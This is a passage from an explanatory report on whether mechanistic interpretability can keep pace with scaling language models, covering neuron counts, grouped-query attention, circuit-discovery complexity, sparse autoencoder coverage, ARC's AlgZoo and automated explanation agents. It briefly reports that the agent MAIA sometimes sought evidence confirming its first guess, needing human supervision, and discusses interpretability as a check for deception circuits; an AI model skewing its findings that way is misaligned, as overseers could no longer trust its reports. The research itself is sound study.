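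| Granite | 2B to 8B | 4-fold | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

inneratom-ai is a little-known group, and it announced these results in its first post on the forum LessWrong, so they deserve some caution until others repeat them. The falling share has independent support. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, measured how many activations they could set to zero while a model kept 99 per cent of its accuracy on a set of tasks. The tolerable share tended to rise with size in Gemma 3, Llama and Qwen2.5, although size alone did not determine it.

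If anything, the test probably understates how fast the number of neurons rises. A larger model has less avoidable error, so a 2.9 per cent rise in loss undoes more of what it has learned. In the corrected scaling formula, with 20 training tokens per parameter, such a rise adds 8 per cent to the avoidable loss of a 270-million-parameter model and 27 per cent to that of a 27-billion-parameter one. A budget that took the same fraction of each model's learning would have forced the larger model to keep more neurons. (The formula was not fitted to Gemma, so the figures only illustrate the point.)

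For explaining a model's answers, the number of neurons involved matters more than their share of the total. A researcher tracing one prediction through the largest Gemma model can ignore nearly four-fifths of its neurons, but the rest are still 20 times as many as a researcher would need to examine in the smallest model. A researcher labeling the whole network can't ignore any neurons, and the largest model has 36 times as many to label.

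Whether explanation falls behind depends on how these figures compare with training compute. If developers increase data in proportion to parameters, a model with 100 times the parameters takes 10,000 times the compute to train. The neurons needed per token grow only 20.5-fold, and the possible links between them grow about 420-fold, roughly the square of that. But if developers train every size on the same amount of data, compute grows only 100-fold, less than the growth in links. Tracing every link might therefore take less or more work relative to training, depending on how developers scale.

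In the vision models they tested, Zimmermann and colleagues also found no meaningful relation between how few images activate a unit and how easily people can interpret it.

### Attention and the concentration of circuits

Counting neurons leaves out attention. In the single-author preprint *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) argues that the type of attention is a better predictor of circuit concentration than the number of parameters.

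In standard multi-head attention, every head computes its own queries and keys, as well as its own values, which are the content that it moves. For head i, with d numbers in each key,

output_i = softmax(Q_i K_iᵀ / √d) V_i

where softmax turns the match scores into weights that add up to 1. While a model writes, it has to store the keys and values of all earlier tokens, which takes a great deal of memory. Grouped-query attention saves memory by making several heads share one set:

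output_i = softmax(Q_i K_gᵀ / √d) V_g

Here g is the group that head i belongs to. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 query heads in each layer but only four sets of keys and values, so seven heads share each set, and the model stores a seventh as many keys and values as it would if every head had its own. Heads that share a set can still attend to different positions because their queries differ, but they all use the same values.

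Venkatesh compared three Pythia models, which use multi-head attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention. He tested them on the indirect-object task studied in GPT-2 small, induction (continuing a repeated sequence of random tokens), and recall of simple facts. For each task, he ablated attention heads in order of importance and counted how many he had to ablate to eliminate 80 per cent of the model's performance.

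| Model | Indirect object | Induction | Facts known to all models in the family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | no working circuit | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The families differ far more from each other than the sizes within a family do, and the Pythia figures show no steady trend with size. (For facts in the smallest Qwen model, the text of the preprint gives eight ablations and its table gives one.)

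Part of the gap comes from counting ablations rather than query heads. Removing one shared set of values disables every query head that relies on it, so six ablations in Qwen2.5-7B could affect as many as 42 query heads, more than the 28 that Pythia-6.9B needed for induction. On the indirect-object task, one ablation could affect seven heads, more than in any Pythia model. Only the gap in factual recall is too large to explain this way.

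A second problem is that in the two larger Qwen models, the most important head for indirect objects and the most important one for facts are both in the first layer. Removing a component that early may damage nearly everything the model does, in which case the test hasn't found a circuit specific to names or capitals. Venkatesh ablated heads in other layers as a control and saw no damage, but one would also have to check whether unrelated skills survive when the first-layer head is removed.

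The two families also differ in training data and recipe, as Venkatesh acknowledges, and he worded the factual questions differently for each. A fair test would compare matched models trained with and without grouped-query attention. This would be worth doing because most frontier models already use some form of sharing. The survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (Singh, 2026) gives both standard and grouped-query attention 6 out of 10 for interpretability, but that is one person's rating and mostly reflects which tools exist.

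### How hard it is to find the smallest circuit

All these studies used shortcuts to find important components, and none showed that it had found the smallest sufficient set. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) examines how hard it is in principle to find that set. It frames the problem as deciding whether a network contains a circuit of at most u neurons that, by itself, produces the same output as the whole network on a given input.

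They proved that this problem is NP-complete for an MLP on its own. Anyone can check a proposed circuit quickly by running it, but no known method finds one quickly in every possible network. Trying every subset is infeasible, since even 100 neurons have about 10³⁰ subsets. The problem stays hard even if the network is shallow or the circuit may exceed the smallest one by a fixed number of neurons. If the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, the problem belongs to a class that researchers believe is harder still, because even checking a proposed circuit requires showing that it fails on no input.

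Removing a network's parts one at a time is a sensible shortcut for finding which parts it needs, but it can mislead, as a toy example adapted from Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, shows. Suppose a network has three parts. The first outputs y, and the other two both output x. The network's answer is 1 if an odd number of its parts output 1. The two copies of x always cancel, so the answer is always y, and the first part alone is enough. But a researcher who removes one part at a time will find that every removal changes some answers, and will conclude that the circuit needs all three.

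Proofs of this kind concern the worst case. They show that in some networks the smallest circuits are extremely hard to find, but training might never produce such networks. Engineers routinely solve large instances of other NP-complete problems, such as scheduling and checking chip designs, because practical instances have structure that software can exploit. Adolfi and colleagues point out that their single-input problem can be translated into one of these well-studied problems, but they think the evidence so far suggests that trained networks lack such helpful structure.

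Adolfi and colleagues also describe an easier goal, finding a "quasi-minimal" circuit, which reproduces the output and contains at least one neuron it is known to need. If the neurons are removed one at a time, in any fixed order, some single removal must break the output, because the full network gives the right output and the empty one doesn't. Repeatedly halving the range finds such a removal in about 21 tests, even among the 1.6 million neurons of Qwen3-32B. The resulting circuit may contain many unnecessary neurons, so this is a much weaker result than finding the smallest circuit.

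Hadad and colleagues tried to get closer to the smallest circuit by looking for "blocking sets", small groups of components from which every working circuit must include at least one member. No working circuit can therefore be smaller than the smallest selection that includes a member of every blocking set. Finding that selection is itself NP-complete, but existing software often does it quickly. In some runs, a circuit they had found by removing one component at a time was the same size as this selection, which proves that no smaller working circuit exists.

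They also proved that their circuits stay faithful under every small change to the input within a set range. In a network that reads handwritten digits, only 19 per cent of the circuits found by ordinary testing met that standard. Circuits with this guarantee had about 16 neurons instead of 13, but each took around ten minutes to find instead of a third of a second. For a network that classifies small colour photographs, the time rose from a quarter of a second to 50 minutes. These networks are tiny, and the verification software can't yet handle state-of-the-art models.

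The complexity results therefore matter most to people who want guarantees. Lieberum and colleagues learned something about Chinchilla without finding the smallest circuit in it. Showing that a model contains no circuit for deception is harder, and anyone attempting it would have to rely on trained networks being easier to analyze than the worst case.

### Size, architecture and task

Developers rarely change a model's size alone, so it is hard to separate the effects of size from those of other changes, but a few experiments hold size fixed. *Sparsing Law* (2024) compared language models with the same number of parameters and different shapes. Deeper, narrower models used a smaller share of their neurons, up to a point. Among models of the same size, more training data reduced the share of active neurons in those using the ReLU activation function but increased it in those using SiLU, the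 function in most recent models.

Even the effect of size alone can reverse as a network grows. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (2022) found that widening small networks trained on a fixed dataset first raised the share of active neurons and then lowered it. The share peaked near the width at which the network could just fit its training data.

The current language models in inneratom-ai's study also differ by family. Granite's 2-billion-parameter model needs about 121,000 neurons per token, more than OLMo's 7-billion-parameter model. Within each family, larger models reliably use more neurons, but size alone isn't enough to predict the number.

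The task makes a large difference even within one model. In a diffusion language model with 8 billion parameters, Szatkowski and colleagues could silence 83 per cent of activations on questions about everyday physical situations, but only 51 per cent on puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. More activations could usually be silenced on easier tasks, though there were many exceptions. Venkatesh found an even larger contrast in Pythia-6.9B. It took 93 ablations to destroy recall of the easier facts, which all three Pythia models could recall, but only four for the longer list of facts that this model could recall. The model may have been less confident about the harder facts, so a little damage could change its answers even if the circuits for those facts were no simpler.

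None of this shows that a given skill becomes harder to explain when a larger model has it. The clearest test would be to train one architecture at several sizes on the same data and trace the same skills in each. This would leave out skills that appear only in the largest models, such as choosing the right letter in Chinchilla, and those are often the ones people most want explained.

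## How much of a model's computation current explanations capture

Keeping pace with larger models also depends on how much of current models researchers have already explained. Published figures for large language models range from less than 0.01 per cent to 98 per cent, mostly because researchers chose to count different things.

### From a rise in loss to effective compute

Researchers usually test a sparse autoencoder by running the model on ordinary text and replacing the activations at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction of them. If the reconstruction lacks something that the later layers need, the model's loss rises.

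A common way to turn this rise into a percentage is to compare it with the damage from setting the same activations to zero:

share recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_model)

L_model is the loss of the untouched model, L_SAE is its loss with the reconstruction, and L_zero is its loss with zeros.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4. It recovered 98.2 per cent of the loss. The researchers distrusted this kind of score because zeroing the residual stream, the baseline for comparison, damages a model so badly that even a very poor reconstruction looks good. They preferred to measure effective compute, the amount needed to train an ordinary model to the same loss. When the reconstruction replaced the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained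 with 10 per cent of its compute.

The scaling law shows how the same autoencoder can score both 98 and 10 per cent. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's loss, so take Chinchilla, whose loss is 1.9739 by the corrected formula. A model trained with a tenth of the compute would have about a third of the parameters and a third of the data (each divided by the square root of 10):

L = 1.8172 + 0.1216 + 0.1146 = 2.0534

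The autoencoder raises the loss by only 0.08, or 4 per cent, and the typical probability of the correct next token falls from 13.9 to 12.8 per cent. Raising Chinchilla's loss by this much would reduce its effective compute by nine-tenths. If zeroing the layer raised the loss to 6.39, the autoencoder would recover 98.2 per cent of that increase, the same as OpenAI's. If zeroing instead left the model guessing evenly among 100,000 tokens, with a loss of 11.5, the score would be 99.2 per cent, although the autoencoder would be no better.

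The table applies both measures to Chinchilla, with 6.39 as the loss after zeroing.

| Rise in loss | Share recovered | Effective compute left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.8% | 71% |
| 0.02 | 99.5% | 51% |
| 0.04 | 99.1% | 28% |
| 0.08 | 98.2% | 10% |
| 0.20 | 95.5% | 1% |

Effective compute is so sensitive because training can only reduce the part of the loss above the floor, E. For Chinchilla this avoidable part is 0.157, so a rise of 0.08 increases it by half. If r is the proportional increase in avoidable loss, the share of compute left is roughly

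C_eff / C = (1 + r)^(−5.6)

Larger models have less avoidable loss, so for a model trained with 100 times Chinchilla's compute, a 0.08 rise in loss would leave only about 1 per cent of its effective compute. An autoencoder therefore has to become more accurate as models grow to preserve the same share of effective compute.

The conversion is safer than most uses of a scaling law because it applies the law to models smaller than the one under study. Developers have often trained such models, so the conversion avoids the long extrapolations that Mlodozeniec and Frei found unreliable.

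The autoencoder might have scored 10 per cent because it missed many rare features or because it added a little noise to all of them, so the result doesn't show what fraction of GPT-4's features or facts it found. The measure also doesn't require anyone to understand the features. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide autoencoder could reproduce every activation perfectly by giving each one its own entry, which would explain nothing.

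### What the 2024 autoencoders missed

OpenAI's autoencoder covered the residual stream at only one layer, five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. OpenAI also trained it on passages of only 64 tokens, so it could not learn features that depend on longer text.

Gao and colleagues fixed the number of features active on each token, k, and measured how the reconstruction error fell as they increased the total number, n. With k set to 32, their fitted formula for GPT-4 reduces to

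error ≈ 0.20 + 1.49 × n^(−0.163)

Always guessing the average activation would give an error of 1. With 16 million features, the formula gives 0.30. If only 32 features can be active at once, an error of about 0.20 would remain however large the dictionary became. Allowing 128 active features would lower that minimum only slightly, to 0.18.

The researchers don't know what the floor consists of. It could be noise, which nobody needs to explain, or structure that a short list of features can't express.

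The rest of the error falls slowly as features are added. Halving it would take about 71 times as many features, or more than a billion. Gao and colleagues found that the number of training tokens an autoencoder needs grows roughly as the number of features to the power 0.65. If training compute is proportional to features multiplied by tokens, halving this part of the error would take about 1,100 times as much compute. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the fitted runs, and they expect the trend in tokens to break at some point, so it indicates only that the compute needed rises steeply.

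Their comparison of several models in the GPT-4 family bears most directly on whether understanding can keep pace with scaling. With k fixed, larger models needed larger autoencoders to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly than smaller models' did as the autoencoders grew.

Anthropic's autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet, from May 2024, reproduced at least 65 per cent of the variation in activations at the model's middle layer. The largest had 34 million features, but according to Gao and colleagues only 12 million were alive, meaning that they had activated at least once in ten million tokens. Amodei's figure of more than 30 million features for this model therefore seems to include many dead features. If a small model contains a billion concepts, as he guessed, 12 million would be 1.2 per cent of them rather than 3 per cent. OpenAI's training method left only 7 per cent of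 its 16 million features dead.

Another way to measure coverage is to look for things the model is known to represent. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Anthropic's researchers found features for only about 60 per cent of them. This test avoids guessing the total number of features, but it works only for knowledge that somebody thinks to check, which is more likely to be common than rare.

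A feature that an autoencoder has found still needs a correct description. Gao and colleagues cite one that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "the word stop" scores high on an earlier test because it covers every case in which the feature is active, and the test gives little weight to the many cases in which the feature is inactive. They expect this problem to get worse as autoencoders grow, because the features become more specific and broad descriptions fit them less well.

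### Prompts, neurons and Hilton's estimate

In March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues reported that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the prompts themselves, so the figure does not estimate how often the method works in ordinary use. They also wrote that even their successful cases captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

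Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs of an 18-layer research model with cross-layer transcoders, without the error nodes that normally correct the result. The replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on about half of a varied set of prompts. This test is stricter than OpenAI's because errors can build up from layer to layer.

No developer appears to have published a newer effective-compute figure for a frontier model. Most figures from 2026 are about neurons, and those from inneratom-ai measure how many neurons a model needs, not how many anyone understands.

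| Date | Model | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet | at least 65% | variation in one layer's activations that an autoencoder reproduced |
| June 2024 | GPT-4 | 98.2% | loss recovered, compared with zeroing one layer |
| June 2024 | GPT-4 | 10% | effective compute left after replacing one layer |
| March 2025 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | about 25% | prompts tried on which graphs gave satisfying insight |
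| October 2026 | Qwen3-32B | about 90% | neuron poles with one main job |
| November 2026 | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | reversible damage from removing one neuron that its description repaired |

Each figure in the table counts something different, so together they are not evidence that coverage rose from 10 per cent in 2024 to 90 per cent in 2026.

The lowest estimate, less than 0.01 per cent, comes from Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which develops theoretical methods for predicting what a model will do. According to *Media Monitor*, he gave it in October 2026, when he also wrote that Cammarata's essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. The estimate, as reported, has no unit.

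The 0.01 per cent could refer to parameters, in which case it would be 100 million parameters of a trillion-parameter model. Hilton (2026) writes in *AlgZoo* that, of the networks in a test collection, the largest that ARC believes it "more-or-less" fully understands has 32 parameters. By that standard, 0.01 per cent would be far too high.

Hilton's estimate of 0.01 per cent could also refer to effective compute. That share of Chinchilla's compute would train a model with 700 million parameters to a loss of about 2.63. Nobody can write an algorithm that predicts text that well and that a person could follow, so the estimate is generous on this reading too. It is far too low only if it refers to the share of parts that have been labelled. Hilton was answering an essay about labelled parts, so he presumably meant something more demanding, and the number is best read as a judgement that the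 share is tiny.

### When several explanations fit

Even 100 per cent coverage would not show that an explanation is the only valid one, because more than one explanation can reproduce the same behaviour. In 2025, Maxime Méloux and colleagues tested this on networks that computed simple logical functions and were small enough for the researchers to list every candidate explanation. Several circuits reproduced the behaviour of a single network, and a single circuit often had several valid interpretations. When the researchers started from candidate algorithms instead, more than one algorithm matched the network's internals.

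A small example shows how this happens. Suppose a network has to output 1 when exactly one of its inputs, a and b, is 1. One pair of neurons supplies P and another pair supplies Q:

P = ReLU(a + b) − 2 ReLU(a + b − 1)

Q = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)

The network answers 1 if the average of P and Q is above 0.25. On all four possible inputs, P and Q are both 1 when the answer should be 1 and both 0 otherwise. Deleting either pair of neurons at most halves the average, so the answers stay correct. One researcher could therefore report that the network uses the neurons in P to count the ones and cancel the result if there are two. Another could report that it uses the neurons in Q to measure the difference between the inputs. Both explanations pass every test on the four inputs, but they share no neurons.

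P and Q differ on unfamiliar inputs. If a is 2 and b is 0, P is 0 and Q is 2, so the full network outputs 1, while the circuit for P alone outputs 0. Anyone who relied on P alone would predict the wrong output, even though P covered the original task perfectly.

Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that an explanation doesn't need to be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. This seems right for a known set of inputs. It is less reassuring for people who want to predict what a model will do in new situations, where two explanations that fit the known inputs equally well can lead to different predictions.

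Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem, because the features they find depend on the seed, which determines the random numbers from which training starts. Barez and colleagues list this instability among the method's failure modes. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose measured it in 2025 by training autoencoders on the same activations from Llama 3 8B with different seeds. In an autoencoder with about 131,000 features, only 30 per cent of the features also appeared under another seed. Each set of features may include real ones that the others missed, but a researcher can't treat any one set as the definitive list of the model's parts.

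### One task, two algorithms

Networks trained on the same task can also learn different algorithms. In 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues trained many small networks on modular addition, the task in which Nanda and colleagues had found the rotating "clock" method. Some networks learned the clock, others learned the "pizza" method, and some used more complicated procedures. Small changes to a network's design or starting weights could change which method it learned.

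Both methods place each number on a circle. The clock adds the two angles, α and β, by multiplying their sines and cosines. The pizza method takes the midpoint between the two points instead, which requires only addition:

(cos α + cos β)/2 = cos((α − β)/2) × cos((α + β)/2)

(sin α + sin β)/2 = cos((α − β)/2) × sin((α + β)/2)

The midpoint lies on a line through the centre whose direction depends only on α + β, so pairs of numbers with the same sum have midpoints on the same line. These lines divide the circle into slices, like a pizza, and the network computes the sum from the slice containing the midpoint.

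The shared factor, cos((α − β)/2), is a weakness that the clock doesn't have. For 70 + 60 at frequency 14, the midpoint is 0.73 of the way from the centre to the edge, so its direction is clear. For 70 + 66, the two points are almost opposite each other and the midpoint is only 0.014 of the way out. That frequency then gives the network almost no information, so it must rely on the others. Zhong and colleagues told the methods apart by checking whether a network's confidence depended on how far apart the two numbers were.

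Two networks can thus have nearly perfect accuracy on the same task and still have different weak points. As models scale, an explanation of one model may not apply to its successor, even for a skill that both have, so researchers would at least have to check it again. Checking may take much less work than finding the explanation did, since it is easier to test a proposed algorithm than to discover one.

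### Explanations that support a proof

The tests described so far all measure a network on a sample of inputs. In 2024, Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues set a stricter standard, requiring an explanation to help prove a lower bound on the network's accuracy across all possible inputs.

One study used one-layer transformers that read a short list of numbers and output the largest. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴ possible lists, or about 16.8 million. A computer can run the network on all of them, which proves its exact accuracy without anyone understanding how it works. This method doesn't scale, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens already gives 10²⁰ sequences of four tokens.

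A shorter proof has to use the mechanism. These networks attend most to the largest number and copy it to the output. Suppose, for illustration, that a number's attention score is always at least 2 higher than the score of any smaller number. In the worst case, the largest number appears once and the other three are all close behind it. It still receives at least

1 / (1 + 3e^(−2)) = 0.71

of the attention. If the network copies numbers cleanly, this one calculation covers millions of lists.

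Suppose that the gap between 8 and 9 is only 0.5. On the list 9, 8, 8, 8, the 9 gets 35 per cent of the attention and the 8s share 65 per cent, so the network may answer 8. A short proof that considers only the worst case for each largest number would have to count every list whose largest number is 9 as a possible error. A longer proof could treat lists with different numbers of 8s separately and show that the network is right when there is only one 8. Shorter proofs give looser bounds because they must count every case they don't examine as a possible error.

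Gross and colleagues built 102 proof strategies and tried them on networks trained from 151 random seeds. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. Proofs are therefore a useful way to measure explanations. If an explanation can't be used to shorten the proof without making the bound much looser, it has probably left something out.

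The main obstacle they identified is the accumulation of small errors with no pattern. For example, an explanation might account for all of a network's output except 10,000 leftover terms, each either 0.01 or −0.01. If their signs are effectively random, the total will typically be about 1. But a proof that has no compact description of the signs must allow for all the signs being the same, which gives a total of 100. If the right answer leads by 5, the network will almost never be wrong, but the proof can't establish that. Larger networks have far more of these terms, so such proofs are harder for them even if their main mechanisms remain simple.

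### AlgZoo and networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters

ARC wants explanations that are weaker than proofs but stronger than descriptions. Hilton treats an explanation as a "mechanistic estimate" of how well a network performs, calculated from the network's structure rather than by testing it on examples. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, admits that ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic". His working rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour, whether in the whole model or in any of its components. Unlike a proof, an estimate doesn't have to allow for the worst case.

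In January 2026, ARC released AlgZoo, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, as test cases for this standard. In the family that ARC has studied longest, each network reads a list of numbers one at a time and has to report the position of the second-largest. It keeps a short vector of activations, h, and updates it with each new number, x:

h_new = ReLU(W_hh h + W_hi x)

After the last number, another matrix turns h into a score for each position.

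The smallest network discussed in *AlgZoo* has ten parameters and tells which of two numbers is smaller by computing their difference almost exactly and using its sign. ARC's researchers worked out from the weights that the network treats the two numbers equally to within about one part in 2,048 (2¹¹). They calculated that it should therefore be wrong about once in 2π × 2,048 tries, or about 13,000, which closely matches its measured error rate. Estimating the error rate as precisely from random examples would have taken tens of thousands of them.

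Hilton uses a method called surprise accounting to test whether an understanding is full. It adds up, in bits, everything surprising that had to be checked for the explanation, plus whatever remains surprising about the network's performance afterwards. The understanding is full if the total is no more than the number of bits of optimisation that went into choosing the network. Each yes-or-no check adds one bit. For the ten-parameter network, the researchers checked the signs of all ten weights and the sizes of four of them, which added 14 bits. Four comparisons added 4 more and two near-equalities added about 22, for a total of about 40. According to *AlgZoo*, this plausibly meets the test.

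This rules out explanations that list every case. The ReLU function divides the possible inputs into regions, and the network does simple arithmetic within each one. ARC could check the ten-parameter network's regions one by one, but the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps. A full list for a deeper network would soon contain more bits than its weights.

The next network has 32 parameters, takes three numbers as input and is 98.5 per cent accurate. The researchers used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases and roughly matched the efficiency of random sampling.

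Researchers have not fully explained a 432-parameter network that reads ten numbers and identifies the second-largest with 95.3 per cent accuracy. They have identified what 5 of its 16 neurons do. One holds the largest number seen before the latest, and another holds the amount by which the latest exceeds it. After the numbers 3, 1 and 5, for example, these neurons are at about 3 and 2. A third holds the amount by which the largest number so far exceeds the latest. The other two make the same comparison but leave one earlier number out of the maximum. This helps because the maximum without the largest number is the second-largest. The researchers also used this principle to build a 22-neuron network by hand that is right 99 per cent of the time.

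But most of the other 11 neurons in the trained network have dense connections, and the researchers could not match them to the neurons in their own design. They also had not worked out how much their approximations mattered. They could describe part of the network but could not calculate its accuracy of about 95 per cent from its weights. Random sampling is hard to match, since testing the network on 10,000 random lists is enough to measure its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. Hilton writes that matching it would be "a major research breakthrough", and offers the problem as a public challenge.

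The challenge appears to still be open. In the discussion that followed, one person found a simple formula that closely reproduces the inputs to four of the neurons from the largest number so far, the second-largest so far, and the time since the largest appeared. Another found that the network becomes 100 per cent accurate if all but the two largest numbers are set to zero, which suggests that its mistakes come from interference by the smaller ones. Both findings added to what ARC knew, but neither person had derived the network's accuracy from its weights.

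ARC has made more progress on untrained networks. In June, Winer described an algorithm that estimates an MLP's average output on random inputs from its weights. Averaged over networks with random weights, the algorithm is more efficient than sampling. Trained networks are harder because their weights contain structure that such an estimate would miss. ARC hopes to detect this structure as training adds it and pass it to the estimator as "advice". It eventually aims to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic, even if the model has never done so in a test.

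Hilton argues that fully understanding these networks is practically a prerequisite for fully understanding language models, because language models can easily do the same tasks. The argument is sound for anyone who wants complete explanations, but parameter counts are a poor guide to the difficulty. Nanda and colleagues convincingly explained a network with about 227,000 parameters, some 500 times as many as the one ARC could not fully explain. Their network performs modular addition, which has an exact symmetry that lets a few frequencies describe the whole network, and they did not have to derive its accuracy from its weights. Hilton also concedes that ARC's approach counts as ambitious and mechanistic "but perhaps not as 'interpretability'". An algorithm could estimate a model's failure rate very accurately without helping people explain how the model works.

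## Whether AI systems can do the explaining

DeepMind's researchers spent months on part of one skill in Chinchilla, and OpenAI's needed about a day for each small circuit in networks they had trained to be simple. At that rate, people will never explain a frontier model by hand. Even someone who could write a reliable description of a feature in ten minutes would describe only 12,000 in a 2,000-hour working year, and would need more than 1,300 years for the 16 million features that OpenAI's autoencoder had for one layer of GPT-4. Developers can't hire enough people for this, but if AI systems did the explaining, developers could do more of it by buying more chips, as they do for scaling.

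### Proposing a description and scoring it

Researchers first automated the simplest kind of explanation, a description of what a component responds to. The standard method uses one language model to propose a description and another to test it.

1. Researchers run the network under study on a large amount of text and record where a component is active.
2. They show the proposer some of those passages, with the activations marked, and ask for a short description.
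3. They give only the description to a second model, the simulator, which predicts the component's activation on each token of other passages.
4. They calculate the correlation between the predicted and true activations. A perfect match scores 1, and predictions unrelated to the truth score about 0.

A description can score high even if it omits something that activates the neuron. Suppose a neuron's activations on five tokens are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 4, with the 8 on "Denver" and the 4 on "Boulder". If the description mentions only Denver, the simulator might predict 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0. The correlation between the predicted and actual activations would still be 0.875.

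Bills, Cammarata and colleagues introduced this method at OpenAI in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). They had GPT-4 describe all 307,200 neurons in the largest version of GPT-2. About 1,000 of the descriptions (0.3 per cent) scored at least 0.8.

A low score may mean that the neuron has no short description, that the proposer missed it, or that the simulator applied a good description badly. OpenAI reports that more capable models wrote better descriptions and that people still wrote better ones than GPT-4, so the proposer was responsible for some of the low scores. Scores also rose when GPT-4 thought of possible counterexamples and revised its description after seeing how the neuron responded to them. But changing the activation function of the network under study also raised scores, so some of the difficulty came from the neurons. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests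 whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* reports that the method worked less well on larger networks.

### Cheaper tests for millions of features

Simulation takes a lot of compute because the second model has to predict a number for every token. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues replaced it with simpler tests in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024). One is a detection test like the one Tigges and colleagues later used on neurons. In another, called "fuzzing", a model sees passages with certain words marked and decides whether the marks are in the right places. A description that names the right words but the wrong contexts can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection, so using both helps to find the error.

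They included passages that don't activate the feature because a typical feature is active in fewer than one context in 10,000. A description that fits every passage that activates a feature, and 1 per cent of those that don't, would score 99.5 per cent on a test with equal numbers of each. In ordinary text, it would fit about 100 passages that don't activate the feature for every one that does.

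The choice of examples also affects the description. When Paulo and colleagues showed the proposer only the strongest activations, it tended to write descriptions that were too narrow. Examples from the whole range of activations sometimes led to descriptions too broad to mean much. In an autoencoder with 131,000 features for Google's Gemma 2 9B, 15 per cent of the features had no examples because they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. Longer passages, or text closer to the autoencoder's training data, activated most of these features.

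Other features make sense only through their effects. One feature in the same model made it write words related to reputation, but no simple property of the input explained when the feature was active. To score a description of such an effect, Paulo and colleagues strengthened the feature while the model wrote, then measured how much the changed text raised the probability that another model assigned to the description. They suggest that effects may stay easy to describe as models improve. But predicting when a feature will be active means approximating all the computation before it, which may be hard in a model that is good at difficult tasks.

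### Agents that design experiments

A proposer that only reads examples can't separate properties that always occur together. If a neuron in an image model is active on pictures of men in suits and ties, a researcher would want to remove the tie from a picture and see whether the neuron is still active. In 2024, Tamar Rott Shaham and colleagues at MIT built an agent called MAIA that could run such tests. They gave a vision-language model tools for finding images that activate a neuron, generating and editing images, and running code. MAIA proposed a description, designed an experiment to test it, and revised the description after seeing the result. Its descriptions predicted neurons' responses about as well as human experts' descriptions did. However, it sometimes looked for evidence that confirmed its first guess, so people had to supervise it.

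More recent agents, including those that wrote Goodfire's descriptions of neurons, apply the same loop to language models. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes a workflow in which an agent forms a hypothesis about a sparse autoencoder feature, tests it and refines it, and can then rate the result on seven measures, including detection and fuzzing. Before starting, the agent asks a language model whether the feature is related to the topics under study, and records a rejection if it isn't. This saves a great deal of work, but it could reject a feature that matters for an unexpected reason.

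### Models that put activations into words

LatentQA, an approach Barez and colleagues discuss, trains one language model to answer questions about another model's activations, which avoids describing components one by one. Researchers might tell the model they are studying to speak like a pirate, record its activations as it reads a user's message, and give them to the answering model with the question "How will the assistant speak?" They know the right answer because they wrote the instruction, so they can train the answering model on many such examples and then ask it about activations whose content they don't know.

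In December 2025, Adam Karvonen and colleagues extended the idea to a wider range of training tasks and called the resulting models "activation oracles". These oracles could recover facts that fine-tuning had put into a model, even when the model's input didn't contain them. This is useful evidence because an oracle that relied only on the input text would have failed.

Such guesses are the main danger in other cases. Suppose researchers want to know whether a model is about to refuse a request, and the model refuses 90 per cent of requests about weapons. An oracle that detected only the topic could be right on 90 per cent of those requests by always predicting refusal, without reading anything about the decision. To catch this, researchers need requests on the same topic that lead to different decisions. The rebuilding step in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' method only partly guards against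 this, because it doesn't check that the words mean what a reader would take them to mean.

Answering a question this way takes about as much compute as running a language model once or twice, however many features the network has. But the answer describes what the model represents at one moment, not the algorithm that produced that representation.

### The cost of describing every component

Paulo and colleagues estimate that describing a million features with Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, would cost $200. Scoring the descriptions costs far more. For 100,000 features, it costs $588 to $676 with the same model, or $5,500 to $6,200 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table applies these prices to Qwen3-32B's neuron poles, to the GPT-4 autoencoder, and to the billion concepts that Amodei guessed even a small model might contain.

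| What is described | Number | Describing | Scoring with Llama | Scoring with Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron poles in Qwen3-32B | 3.3 million | $660 | $19,000–22,000 | $180,000–205,000 |
| Features at one layer of GPT-4 | 16 million | $3,200 | $94,000–108,000 | $880,000–992,000 |
| Amodei's billion concepts | 1 billion | $200,000 | $5.9–6.8 million | $55–62 million |

Sam Altman said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. Describing and scoring one layer's features with Llama would therefore have cost about a thousandth as much. Doing the same for a billion features would have cost 6 or 7 per cent as much as the training, which is substantial but affordable.

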